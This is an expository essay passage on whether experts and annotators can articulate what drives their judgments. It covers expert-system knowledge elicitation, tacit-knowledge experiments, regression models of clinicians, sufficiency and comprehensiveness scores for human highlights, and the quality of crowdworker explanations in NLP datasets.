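Suppose, as an invented example, that the specialist had at first mentioned only obstruction and poor gas transfer. The program diagnoses emphysema in a patient who has both problems but whose lungs are of normal size. The specialist disagrees, so the engineer takes him back through the chain of rules until he finds the step he objects to, and asks what is different about this patient. He says that the lungs aren't overinflated. She adds a requirement about lung capacity and runs the case again. She also reruns the earlier cases to check whether the change has made any correct diagnoses wrong.

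Feigenbaum's group automated much of this procedure in a program called TEIRESIAS. Feigenbaum reports that during the work on PUFF, the specialist was sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated by the gaps in his own rules and by wrong diagnoses that followed logically from them.

In the illustration, lung capacity affected the specialist's judgment, but he left it out when he stated the rule and named it only when he saw a case that depended on it. He might have made up a condition that repaired that one case. Testing the finished rules on cases that nobody used to write them guards against this. On 150 such cases, PUFF agreed with expert diagnoses about 90 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the disease and on how closely the severity had to match. The rules therefore captured most of what mattered to the diagnoses. They may still misdescribe how the specialist thinks, since a different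 set of rules could give the same answers.

PUFF took less than 50 hours of the specialist's time and less than 20 person-weeks of engineering, which is hardly a bottleneck. But the engineers reused the reasoning machinery of an older program, MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections and meningitis and recommended drugs. MYCIN's rules also came from experts, and they worked well. In a preliminary evaluation outside the clinic, most of a panel of expert judges considered the program's decisions the same as, or as good as, what they would have done themselves in 90 percent of the cases. Another system of this kind, XCON, worked out the parts needed for customers' computer orders at Digital Equipment Corporation during the 1980s.

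These examples are all successes, and they come from narrow fields. In *Expert Systems* (1986), Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik compared project results with expectations they considered unrealistic, and proposed guidelines for choosing suitable applications. The successes do at least show that experts can sometimes say something useful about how they decide.

### Rules from experts and rules from cases

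The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up the experts' difficulty in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), where he claimed that we can know more than we can tell. He called such knowledge tacit. His example was that we can pick out a familiar face from a thousand others without being able to say how.

If experts know more than they tell, a program that learns from cases might do better than one that relies on their rules. Michalski and Chilausky (1980) compared the two approaches on soybean diseases in *Knowledge acquisition by encoding expert rules versus computer induction from examples*. They wrote one set of diagnostic rules from what experts told them, and a program called AQ11 derived another from diagnosed examples. To their surprise, the learned rules classified cases more accurately.

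This does not show that the experts had knowledge they failed to express. Michalski and Chilausky compared two sets of rules with each other, and the examples may have contained regularities that no plant pathologist had noticed. To find unspoken knowledge, they would have had to show that the experts diagnosed the same plants better than their own rules did. AQ11 also relied on background knowledge that experts supplied, so its rules did not come from examples alone.

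META-DENDRAL, a program from Feigenbaum's group, gives a result more favorable to experts. It derived rules about how molecules break apart in a mass spectrometer, an instrument chemists use to identify them. In some tests, it reproduced sets of rules that the group had already obtained from chemists. The chemists' rules were evidently accurate, but they described molecules, and a chemist can be right about where a molecule breaks without knowing which features of a spectrum draw her attention.

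### Learning to run a sugar factory

Berry and Broadbent tested the separation between skill and description in the laboratory. In *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (1984), Berry and Broadbent had people control simple simulated systems on a computer. In one of them, players set the number of workers in a sugar factory and tried to keep its output at a target. The output followed the equation

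P(now) = 2 × W − P(before)

where P is output in thousands of tons and W is the number of workers in hundreds. Both stay between 1 and 12, and on about two thirds of the turns the computer also moves the output up or down by one. If the factory has just produced 5,000 tons and the player hires 800 workers, for example, it next produces 11,000 tons, give or take the random change.

Practice made people better at controlling the system but no better at answering questions about it. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control. People who controlled the system better tended to give worse answers. Many psychologists took this as evidence for two kinds of learning, only one of which people can report.

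Eleven years later, in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995) proposed a more ordinary explanation for the worse answers, which is that good players see fewer combinations of output and workforce than poor players do. With a target of 9,000 tons, a player who reaches it and keeps hiring 900 workers will stay close to it, because 2 × 9 − 9 = 9. The questionnaire asks about combinations from all over the range, most of which the good player has never seen.

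Buchner and colleagues found the pattern they expected in two experiments, though only under certain conditions. Better players had seen fewer different changes of output, and people who had seen more of them answered more questions correctly. In the first experiment, the 38 students could evidently report something, because they got an average of 5 out of 12 questions right. Random guessing would have given an average of no more than 3, since at most 3 of the 12 possible answers to each question counted as correct.

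This explains well why good players gave worse answers. It is less clear whether it explains why practice failed to improve people's answers, since extra turns should have shown them at least a few new combinations. In later experiments, Berry and Broadbent found that the obviousness of the link between a decision and its effect matters a great deal. In the sugar factory the link is obscure because output depends on the previous output as well as the workforce.

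### What surgeons leave out

Studies of surgeons come closer to ordinary expertise. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) is about the cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. Researchers filmed three experts teaching it and compared what they said with a list of 46 steps compiled from interviews with three other surgeons.

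| Kind of step | On the list | Omitted by the average expert |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Actions | 27 | 14 (51%) |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 (73%) |

The experts also explained how to perform an action only 13 percent of the time. The researchers then questioned the same three experts using cognitive task analysis, a structured interview in which the interviewer takes a specialist through a task and asks about its steps and decisions. The experts described an average of 20 of the 46 steps before any prompting and 31 with prompting.

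Some of the omissions in the lessons may be weak evidence about the experts' knowledge. A teacher may skip what she thinks her students know, or show a movement with her hands instead of describing it. The list also came from interviews, so it could include only steps that at least one surgeon could describe. The study would not count any other step as an omission.

In a similar study, *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, ten trauma surgeons described how to perform an emergency shunt procedure. Four described it from memory and omitted nearly 70 percent of the necessary decision steps. Five others had instruments and visual aids available, and those who used them heavily gave more complete descriptions. The structured interview produced the best description, but only one surgeon was interviewed that way.

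### Models that outperform the experts they imitate

An expert's decisions can also fall short of her own rule. *Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) analyzed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists. Each had read 861 patients' scores on 11 scales of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg modeled each psychologist's ratings as a weighted sum of those scores, without using the patients' actual diagnoses.

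Twenty-five of the 29 models (86 percent) predicted the actual diagnoses better than the psychologists they imitated. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.31 for the models and 0.28 for the psychologists. When Goldberg built each model from a tenth of the cases and tested it on the rest, the models were still more accurate in 72 percent of the comparisons.

A model can beat its original because it is consistent. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same profile differently on different days, and the model does not. Goldberg derives the model's advantage as

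advantage = G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ) − C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₛ measures how well a weighted sum predicts the psychologist's ratings, and Rₑ measures how well the best weighted sum predicts the diagnoses. G is the agreement between those two sums. C is positive if the psychologist tends to depart from her own weighted sum in the right direction. On average, Rₛ was 0.77, Rₑ was 0.46, G was 0.68 and C was 0.08. The first term, the gain from consistency, is then about 0.072. The second, the loss from ignoring any knowledge of the psychologist's that a weighted sum can't express, is about 0.046. The difference, about 0.026, is close to the 0.028 advantage Goldberg observed.

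The psychologists probably had a little useful knowledge that the models missed, but their inconsistency reduced their accuracy more than this knowledge improved it. Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings removed much of the inconsistency, and the average (0.35) did slightly better than a model of that average (0.33).

Goldberg never asked the psychologists for their rules, so his study can't show whether they could have stated them. It does show that when someone's decisions don't match her rule, the rule may still be a good account of what she is trying to do, because she may be applying it inconsistently.

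A model that predicts a person's judgments well may not describe how the person makes them. Goldberg cites an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson in which people learned to judge objects by a rule that combined size, shape and color and was designed not to be a weighted sum. One person's answers correlated 0.84 with the correct ones, yet a weighted sum fitted to those answers reached 0.89.

A reward model could improve on its raters for the same reason, by smoothing out their random errors, but it would still pick up a steady preference for longer answers. Cronbach and Gleser, whom Goldberg quotes, warned that a model will also copy any misconception its judges share.

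### Why experts leave things out

Some knowledge may never have been in words. Dienes and Berry (1997) review experiments in which people learned to control systems or sort items but could not freely describe how they did it. Chick sexers, a popular example from working life, tell male from female chicks on the day they hatch. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that they say they have no idea how they do it in many cases. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, report that experts sort 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98 percent accuracy, looking at each for less than half a second.

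Yet Biederman and Shiffrar turned much of this skill into brief instructions. They showed novices 18 photographs of chicks, then told them where to look and which shape to look for, and the novices' judgments improved greatly. The instructions don't replace the training, because finding the right spot on a struggling chick in half a second is harder than judging a photograph. But even if a sexer can't describe a cue, someone else may be able to. The sugar factory study is better evidence for knowledge that was never verbal, because practice improved people's control of the factory without improving their answers to the questionnaire. Still, the questionnaire may have missed what they knew.

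Other knowledge starts out in words and becomes automatic with practice, as Ericsson and Simon's account of memory would predict. The cricothyrotomy study gives this explanation for the steps surgeons left out of their descriptions. It is plausible, since surgeons learn procedures partly from books and spoken instruction. But the omissions alone don't establish it, because inexperienced surgeons also leave out steps, and the study did not compare experts' descriptions with any they gave as trainees.

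Experts may also leave out things they know because the question is a bad one. This explanation has the most direct support, because in several of these studies people reported more when asked a different question, though their knowledge had not changed. Prompting recovered 11 of the 26 steps that the surgeons had left out of their unprompted descriptions. Polanyi noted that witnesses who can't describe a face can often assemble it from a police collection of pictures of noses and mouths, though he added that they still can't say how they match the pieces to their memory. Prompting can also mislead, since people asked about a step may say they perform it when they never do. Even after prompting, the surgeons had not described 15 of the 46 steps, so the other explanations may also apply.

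A rater who writes down why she chose an answer is giving the kind of free description in which the surgeons left out more than half of the steps. An investigator using the engineers' method would look for a case where her stated reason gives the wrong result. If she writes "more accurate," he could show her pairs of equally accurate answers that differ in length. If she consistently prefers the longer one, he can ask what makes it better, and she may then mention its length or extra detail.

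## Whether highlighted passages are sufficient and necessary for a model's prediction

The engineers behind PUFF tested a lung specialist's rules by running them as a program on new cases. Researchers have similarly tested a simpler kind of explanation, the words people highlight to support the label they give a text, such as whether a movie review is favorable or unfavorable. The researchers give a trained language model only the highlighted words, or everything except those words, and check whether it still predicts the same label.

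### What people highlight

How much people highlight depends on whether they are told to mark enough evidence to convince a reader or all the evidence they can find. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) drew this distinction in a benchmark, a shared set of data and tests, built from seven datasets with human highlights. The people who first highlighted its movie reviews did not have to mark all the evidence, and their highlights cover 7.45 percent of the text in a set of 150 reviews. DeYoung and colleagues hired others to mark all the evidence, and those highlights cover 19.10 percent of the text in a set of 50 reviews. In reports of medical trials, the share rose from 1.38 to 4.47 percent. Different people marked different documents, so the instructions may not explain the whole gap. But ordinary highlights can evidently leave out much of what a careful reader would count as evidence.

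People who highlight the same text tend to mark the same words. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 across six of the datasets. For some datasets, DeYoung and colleagues compared each person with a majority that included that person's own vote, which inflates the measured agreement. Agreement also doesn't show that the words influenced anyone's label, because people who share an idea of what good evidence looks like will mark the same words whatever led them to the label.

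Some highlights justify an answer without explaining the highlighter's own judgment. According to *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022), workers on a set of commonsense questions had to highlight words that justified the correct answer.

### The two scores

DeYoung and colleagues define two scores:

sufficiency score = p(full text) − p(highlight alone)

comprehensiveness score = p(full text) − p(text without the highlight)

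p is the probability the model gives to the label it predicted from the full text. A low sufficiency score is good because it means the highlight alone supports the prediction almost as well as the full text. The comprehensiveness score measures necessity, and a high score means p drops substantially when the highlight is removed. Either score can be negative if p rises when part of the text is removed.

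Suppose a model assigns "favorable" a probability of 0.90 given a whole review, 0.55 given only the highlight, and 0.80 given everything else. The sufficiency score is 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35, and the comprehensiveness score is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. The highlight is not sufficient, since the probability is close to chance without the rest of the review. It is not necessary either, since the rest of the review supports the prediction nearly as well as the whole.

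DeYoung and colleagues designed the scores to check the highlights a model produces to explain its own predictions. They used the human highlights as a separate standard and measured how closely the model's highlights matched them. This raises the question of how well the human highlights would score.

### Human highlights in six datasets

In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) scored highlighted passages from six datasets, four of them from ERASER. They used logistic regression, random forests, an LSTM (an older type of neural network) and RoBERTa, a language model with about 117 million parameters. RoBERTa was generally the most accurate. The last column of the table gives their overall verdict on how accurately RoBERTa could label texts from the highlights.

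| Dataset | What the label says | Average share of text highlighted | Accuracy from highlights |
|---|---|---:|---|
| WikiAttack | Whether a comment on Wikipedia contains a personal attack | 19.1% | Poor |
| SST | Whether a short excerpt from a movie review is positive | 34.6% | Poor |
| Movie | Whether a full movie review is positive | 11.3% | Strong |
| MultiRC | Whether an answer to a question about a passage is correct | 22.9% | Strong |
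| FEVER | Whether a passage supports or refutes a claim | 24.0% | Strong |
| E-SNLI | Whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or neither | 25.2% | Mixed |

People had rated the sentiment of individual phrases in SST but had not highlighted passages. Carton and colleagues used an algorithm to select the phrases with stronger ratings than any smaller phrase inside them.

The human highlights often scored badly. Removing them lowered the probability of RoBERTa's prediction by only 0.3 to 0.5, depending on the dataset, so the remaining text often still supported the label. Necessity was much lower for the older models. On ERASER's sufficiency scale, where lower is better, RoBERTa averaged 0.23 for E-SNLI and 0.15 for MultiRC (Carton and colleagues reversed the scale so that higher is better). In five of the six datasets, the highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic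 regression or random forests, even though RoBERTa was more accurate. The same highlights can therefore seem less sufficient just because a researcher has switched to a better model.

The scores also depend on what a model predicts when it sees nothing. A harmless comment in WikiAttack has hardly any highlighted words, because people marked only attacks. RoBERTa predicts "no attack" when it gets an empty text, so an empty highlight looks almost perfectly sufficient for a harmless comment. Carton and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each score with the result for an empty text. Ignoring the limits they set to keep scores between 0 and 1, the corrected scores are:

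corrected sufficiency = (p(highlight alone) − p(empty)) / (p(full text) − p(empty))

corrected necessity = (p(full text) − p(text without the highlight)) / (p(full text) − p(empty))

Higher is better for both corrected scores. In the example of the favorable review, suppose the model gives "favorable" a probability of 0.50 when given no text. The highlight then recovers only 0.05 of the 0.40 that the full text adds, so the corrected sufficiency is about 0.13, and the corrected necessity is 0.25. If the probability with no text is only 0.10, the highlight recovers 0.45 of 0.80, so the corrected sufficiency is about 0.56, and the corrected necessity is about 0.13. In both cases, the uncorrected scores are 0.35 for sufficiency and 0.10 for necessity.

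After the correction, the highlights for harmless WikiAttack comments were barely more informative than no highlight. The correction also removed most of an odd difference in FEVER, where highlights had seemed more necessary for refuting claims than for supporting them. A similar difference between positive and negative reviews in Movie remained, so the model's default prediction could not explain that difference.

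RoBERTa's accuracy settled after one pass through the training data, but the corrected scores kept fluctuating as training continued, especially the sufficiency score for FEVER. Two equally accurate versions of a model can therefore give different sufficiency scores for the same highlights.

A highlight can also lower a model's confidence without making it less accurate. RoBERTa labeled MultiRC answers more accurately from the highlights than from the full passages, despite the average loss of 0.15 in probability. On E-SNLI, its accuracy fell sharply when it saw only highlights, but rose greatly when Carton and colleagues also trained it on highlights alone. In four of the six datasets, at least one of these two methods was more accurate than training and testing on full texts. Human highlights evidently contain useful information, even though they often score badly.

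Carton and colleagues also removed words from the highlights at random, returning them to the rest of the text. In the two sets of movie reviews and WikiAttack, the highlights stayed sufficient until many words had been removed, but their necessity fell quickly. Many of the marked words could apparently support the label by themselves. If a review criticizes a film in five different places, for example, no single passage is likely to be necessary. The opposite happened in E-SNLI and MultiRC, which suggests that the words there supported the label only in combination.

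### Why a highlight can score badly

The most obvious cause of a low comprehensiveness score is that the person left out evidence. In one WikiAttack comment with two insults, the person highlighted only one. That highlight was perfectly sufficient for the model's prediction, but its comprehensiveness score was 0.001 because the other insult was enough to produce the same prediction. Such an omission isn't a mistake if the instructions ask only for enough evidence to convince a reader.

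Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) measured how much omissions matter in a follow-up study, *What to Learn, and How*, which used BERT, a language model similar to RoBERTa. On MultiRC, BERT was right 68.1 percent of the time with the full text and 73.9 percent with the human highlights alone. It kept this advantage until the researchers had randomly removed about 40 percent of the highlighted words. Adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm.

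The highlights also vary widely in quality, which the average doesn't show. BERT answered incorrectly from 26 percent of the highlights, but it would have answered 27 percent of those cases correctly from the full text. By these figures, the highlights corrected about 13 percent of all its answers and made about 7 percent wrong that would have been right.

A highlight may also contain the right evidence but depend on the text around it. One FEVER claim is that *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The passage describes it as Puff Daddy's first studio album and gives its release date, but the human highlight leaves out the title, so a model that gets only the highlight can't tell what the date refers to, as a person reading the page could. The sufficiency score was 0.995, which is close to the worst possible. In another FEVER example, the highlight omits the sentence saying that the film company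 Legendary Entertainment belongs to the Wanda Group, which would show that it is not a subsidiary of Warner Bros. The omission may not be the whole explanation, because the follow-up study's best model still got the claim wrong after selecting the missing sentence.

The model may instead be at fault, because it can use cues that a person would ignore. For example, a model meant to detect arguments may learn to rely on words associated with particular topics. It will then predict the right label without the highlight and may fail with the highlight alone, however good the highlight is.

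The last cause is that the test gives the model text unlike anything it was trained on. Deleting everything except a highlight often leaves fragments, and a model trained on complete sentences may respond to them unpredictably. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives the example of a model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To test whether a word matters, a researcher replaces it with a placeholder. The model never saw the placeholder in training, so its response depends largely on chance factors such as the random numbers used to start training. A score based on that response doesn't measure what the model has learned about the word.

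Hase and colleagues trained models on each text plus a copy with most of its words removed at random. This lowered accuracy on full texts by an average of only 0.7 percentage points and raised accuracy on cut-up texts by up to 22.9 points. They also used a random search to find the words whose removal most reduced the model's confidence. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the resulting comprehensiveness score was 0.56 for ordinary models and 0.32 for those trained on cut-up text, so the selected words looked almost twice as important in ordinary models. The experiment shows that cut-up text can distort scores a lot, but it didn't use human highlights, so it doesn't show how much cut-up text distorts their scores.

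One of Carton and colleagues' examples shows how hard it can be to separate these causes. In an E-SNLI pair, a man sits on a couch in one sentence and is lying on it in the other, and the highlighted words are "sits" and "laying." The highlight was almost completely necessary (score 0.999) but almost completely insufficient (score 0.998). Carton and colleagues attribute this result to the model's failure to learn the expected rule about sitting and lying. Cut-up text seems at least as likely an explanation, because the model's prediction from the full sentences depended heavily on these words.

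Training a model on highlights doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the highlights may give away the answer. In E-SNLI, the highlighting rules depended on the label. People had to mark words in both sentences for contradictions, but could mark words only in the second when the sentences neither implied nor contradicted each other. A model trained on such highlights can learn that a blank first sentence means "neither" without understanding either sentence. In the follow-up study, BERT's accuracy on E-SNLI was 89.7 percent with full text and 73.9 percent with highlights alone, but accuracy with highlights alone rose to nearly 100 percent once BERT had also trained on them. The researchers suggest that accuracy after ordinary training understates how useful highlights are and accuracy after training on highlights overstates it, which for E-SNLI leaves a range from 73.9 to nearly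 100 percent.

### Tests since 2025

The older finding that a highlight's sufficiency depends on the model still holds for small language models, even those of about the same size. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested human highlights and similar markings from other datasets with four models of 110 to 160 million parameters. BERT's confidence in the correct label generally fell when it was given only the highlight, while the confidence of ModernBERT, a newer version, generally rose. On E-SNLI, BERT's sufficiency score differed greatly from those of the other three models.

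Kamp and colleagues also found that models often correctly labeled the texts with bad sufficiency scores. In one test with BERT, correct predictions were 62 percentage points more common among the tenth of texts with the worst sufficiency scores than among the tenth with the best. They conclude that the score reflects the influence of the surrounding text more than the quality of the highlight, and propose calling it "contextual impact." The name is reasonable, but this result follows partly from how they calculate the score. They use the probability of the correct label, which can fall a lot only if the model favored that label to begin with. The pattern also varied between models, and for ModernBERT it almost disappeared in one test and reversed in another.

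Several people had highlighted words in each of a set of hateful and offensive posts. For all four models, the words that at least one person had marked were more sufficient than the words that everyone had marked. Kamp and colleagues take this as a reason to collect highlights from several people, though some of the advantage may come from keeping more of the text.

*Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability* (2025) found a weakness in human highlights of medical reports similar to the one in earlier work. The highlights were about as sufficient as those in older, non-medical datasets but less necessary. They contained crucial information about the diagnosis but covered only a small part of the relevant information in each report.

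Most recent work with large language models addresses different questions. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) tested models that learned a task from a few examples, and found that accuracy was strongly correlated with how well the models' evidence matched human highlights. This suggests that people and models recognize the same passages as relevant, but it doesn't show that the models needed those passages. In *SAE-Audit* (2026), two large models predicted the outcomes of 250 clinical trials and quoted up to five passages from each trial's protocol as evidence. The researchers removed those passages, or kept only them, and did the same with random passages of equal number and length. A comparison with random passages would be useful for human highlights too, because removing any long passage can change a prediction. But the models chose the quoted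 passages themselves, and 16 to 19 percent of the quotations could not be found in the protocols.

Some researchers doubt that deleting words is a good test. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such tests are unsuitable for the explanations large language models give of their own predictions. Asking for an explanation can change the prediction. The model may also answer differently when it runs again, so a single change is not definitive. *LIME-LLM* (2026) proposes using fluent rewrites instead of the fragments that deletion leaves. But a rewrite can introduce new evidence, so someone still has to check that it changed only the highlighted point.

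None of this work shows whether human highlights are sufficient or necessary for today's largest models. Those models might predict more accurately from fragments, which would improve sufficiency. They might also have learned much of the relevant information in training. A model that has learned when *No Way Out* came out can check the claim without the passage, so the highlight's necessity score would be near zero even if every human reader depended on it.

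### Why the scores don't show what moved the person

A score measures how a particular model responds to a highlight, not how the person would have responded to a different text. Suppose a rater calls a movie review unfavorable because it gives the film one star, then highlights "the plot makes no sense" because it seems like better evidence. A model that isn't given star ratings gives "unfavorable" a probability of 0.90 for the full text, 0.88 for the highlight alone and 0.30 for the text without it. The highlight is both sufficient and necessary for the model's prediction, but it did not drive the rater's label. If another rater responds to a sarcastic remark that the model classifies as praise, his highlight can score badly on both measures even though it correctly shows what drove his label.

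The scores would be somewhat more informative about a rater if the model were trained only on her labels. If its predictions then depended on the words she highlighted, that would suggest those words predict how she labels texts. This would be similar to comparing her reported and fitted weights, and would have the same problem with confounding. The usual datasets combine labels from many people, so they don't allow this comparison.

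To find out whether a passage drives people's labels, researchers would have to change what people read. They could give some raters the original review and others a fluent version without the passage, though this would again show only an average effect.

Some influences on a judgment can't be highlighted. The rater who preferred the longer answer about rice could highlight the figure for how long rice keeps, but no words in the answer correspond to its length, the order in which she read the answers, or an error that one of them avoided. Even if she knew that length had influenced her, highlighting would push her toward the figure, whereas she could mention length in a written explanation.

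## Written explanations from crowdworkers

Researchers have collected hundreds of thousands of written explanations from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks through a website. In two of the best-known datasets, the workers saw the correct label before they explained it. Their explanations show what people write when asked to justify a label someone else supplied, but they can't show how well people report what drove their own judgments.

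### How researchers built the two datasets

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added explanations to about 570,000 pairs of sentences, each labeled as an implication, a contradiction or neither. In one pair, the first sentence describes an adult holding a stick, and the second describes an adult walking away empty-handed. A worker explained the label "contradiction" by writing, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

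Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk first highlighted the words they considered essential to the label. They then wrote an explanation using at least half of those words along with others, a rule meant to encourage them to connect the words. The explanation was also supposed to make sense without the original sentences. The web page rejected any explanation that had fewer than three words or copied either sentence.

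*Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoS-E, a dataset of explanations for multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. One question asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the correct answer is "have fun." A worker wrote, "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time."

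The crowdworkers who wrote explanations for CoS-E saw the correct answer and the prompt "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?" They highlighted words in the question and then wrote at least four words of their own. Only one worker explained each question. The first version of CoS-E has 8,560 questions with three answer options each, and the second has 10,962 with five.

### Three defects

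Some explanations only restate the label in a fixed form, such as "Just because [first sentence] doesn't mean [second sentence]." Camburu and colleagues listed such templates, searched E-SNLI for close matches, and collected new explanations for the 11 percent that matched. Rajani and colleagues did the same with explanations saying that the answer was the only correct option.

The search missed explanations that followed a template more loosely. Camburu and colleagues print one example, for a pair in which the first sentence describes a man in an orange vest leaning over a pickup truck and the second describes a man touching a truck. The explanation is that leaning over the truck implies touching it, which follows the template but leaves out the vest. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of 65 datasets, note that explanations in E-SNLI still largely follow 28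 templates. They argue that a template can be informative, as when "X is another form of Y" identifies the two words that matter. That seems right, since a template is a defect only if the words that fill it add nothing.

Other explanations would fit any item. In the larger version of CoS-E, Wiegreffe and Marasović report 522 variants of "this word is the most relevant." The sentence "rivers flow trough valleys" appears 529 times, probably from a single worker. "Health complications" appears 134 times, once to explain why a printer is something you fill with ink. Together, these three groups make up about 11 percent of the explanations.

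An explanation can also support a different label from the one it accompanies. Camburu and colleagues give the example "A woman is a person," which explains why "a woman is in the park" implies "a person is in the park." The same explanation could also accompany the contradiction between "a woman is in the park" and "there is no person in the park," but a reader who saw only the explanation might well guess that the label was "implies."

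Camburu and colleagues trained a neural network to guess the label from the explanation alone, and it was right 96.83 percent of the time. They did not count the explanations that read as if they belonged to another label, but this result implies that E-SNLI contains few of them. The network's accuracy is partly due to wording, because an explanation that begins "Just because" usually goes with the label "neither", whatever comes next.

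For CoS-E, Rajani and colleagues showed people the explanation and the three answer options, but not the question, and asked them to pick the answer. They were right only 52 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. The test is somewhat harsh, because nobody had told the crowdworkers to write explanations that made sense without the question.

Camburu and colleagues graded 1,000 explanations from E-SNLI by hand and found an overall error rate of 9.62 percent. The rate was 19.55 percent when the first sentence implied the second, 9.38 percent for contradictions and 7.26 percent for "neither." Some of this difference comes from stricter grading of implications, where an explanation had to cover every new element in the second sentence. One correct point was enough for the other two labels.

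Two other criticisms of these datasets are weaker than they look. *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* (2023) cites a finding that newly written explanations for CoS-E shared very little wording with the originals. But people can give equally good reasons in different words, and different workers' explanations of the same pair in E-SNLI also shared little wording. Wiegreffe and Marasović worry that too few people wrote E-SNLI, citing its reported average of 860 explanations per worker. That average must be a mistake, because the 6,325 workers would then have written 5.4 million explanations. The dataset's size implies an average of about 100.

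### What an explanation conveys

Whether an explanation is poor depends partly on what it was supposed to convey. Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, sorts the explanations in language datasets into three kinds:

- Evidence points to the relevant part of the text, as a highlight does, without saying how it supports the label.
- A proximal mechanism says how the text leads to the label. For example, "it" refers to the album *No Way Out*, and "on July 1, 1997" says when the album came out, so the album came out in 1997.
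- A procedure is a rule that someone could apply to other cases, such as labeling two people as married if the words "and his wife" come between their names.

Tan treats restating the answer as a failure to convey a mechanism, not as a fourth kind of explanation. In one pair from E-SNLI, the first sentence says that men appear to be attending a gay pride festival, and the second says that men are attending a festival. The worker's explanation was "The men are attending the festival." There seems to be little else she could have written, except that a gay pride festival is a festival. Tan points out that everyday explanations always leave steps out, and in an easy case there may be nothing left to say.

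Tan also argues that explaining a label takes more understanding than choosing it. Most drivers can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain in detail why it does.

### When people judge their own explanations

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had people explain labels they had chosen themselves. Four raters labeled 500 pairs of sentences on which earlier raters had disagreed. The four were master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers. They could give a pair more than one label, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they reviewed all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without names attached, and judged whether each one made sense for its label.

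In one pair, the first sentence says that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second says that they can cost as much as $5.

| Label | Explanation, in brief | Writer's later verdict | Other raters who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Implies | It costs 5 dollars | Rejected | 0 of 3 |
| Neither | The text says only how low the price may be | Accepted | 3 of 3 |
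| Neither | The text gives no maximum price | Accepted | 3 of 3 |
| Contradicts | The text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | Rejected | 2 of 3 |

Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if no one who wrote an explanation for it still accepted that explanation. By this rule, "implies" and "contradicts" are both errors here, though two other raters found the explanation for "contradicts" sensible.

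Across the dataset, the writers did not accept 221 (11 percent) of their own explanations, and 129 (15 percent) of the 878 different labels counted as errors. The paper also reports that raters identified errors in 188 of the 500 pairs. That figure must include pairs where a writer did not accept an explanation but its label was kept, since only 129 labels were removed. Without the errors, the pairs still averaged 1.5 labels each, so much of the original disagreement seems legitimate.

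The method can't fully distinguish a bad label from a bad explanation. If only one rater chose a label and explained it badly, the label counts as an error even if a better explanation would have made it acceptable. The raters also read everyone else's explanations during the review, so some may have changed their minds because they were persuaded, not because they noticed a mistake.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses these data to study differences between raters and between easy and hard pairs. It describes the explanations as capturing people's reasoning while they labeled, rather than later rationalization. Explaining one's own label at the time is better than explaining a stranger's, but the shoppers in the stocking study also explained their own choices immediately, and none mentioned position. The reviewers in *VariErr NLI* judged whether an explanation supported a label,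 which doesn't establish that it led the writer to choose that label.

### Pay, time and minimum lengths

Crowdworkers usually earn a fixed amount per item, so writing a longer explanation lowers their hourly pay. Camburu and colleagues found that workers often gave only one of several required points, and attributed this to the pay incentive. A tight time limit would presumably have a similar effect, favoring the first reason that comes to mind. Neither dataset paper compared pay rates or time limits, so it's unclear how large these effects are.

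A minimum length stops blank answers, but it can't make workers think harder. CoS-E required at least four words, and "Rivers flow trough valleys" has exactly four. "Health complications" has only two, so the check evidently didn't always work. A minimum length might also encourage workers with a short, true reason to add padding that played no part in their judgment.

These pressures are one reason a poor explanation need not mean a poor judgment. Rajani and colleagues cite a figure of 95.3 percent for people's accuracy on the questions behind CoS-E, but the explanations alone led readers to the right answer only about half the time. In *VariErr NLI*, one rater labeled a pair about Jesuits in Asia as a contradiction and explained that they "did not try to expand their territory." On review, this rater was unsure that the explanation made sense, but the other three raters had chosen the same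 label and stood by their own explanations. A developer who throws out every label with a weak explanation will probably lose some good labels.

### Explanations written by language models

Crowdworkers wrote the explanations in e-SNLI and CoS-E before chatbots were widely available. Today a worker can paste the question into a chatbot and get a fluent, specific explanation that passes all the filters described above. If she chose the label herself and a chatbot wrote the reason, that reason may be unrelated to her judgment.

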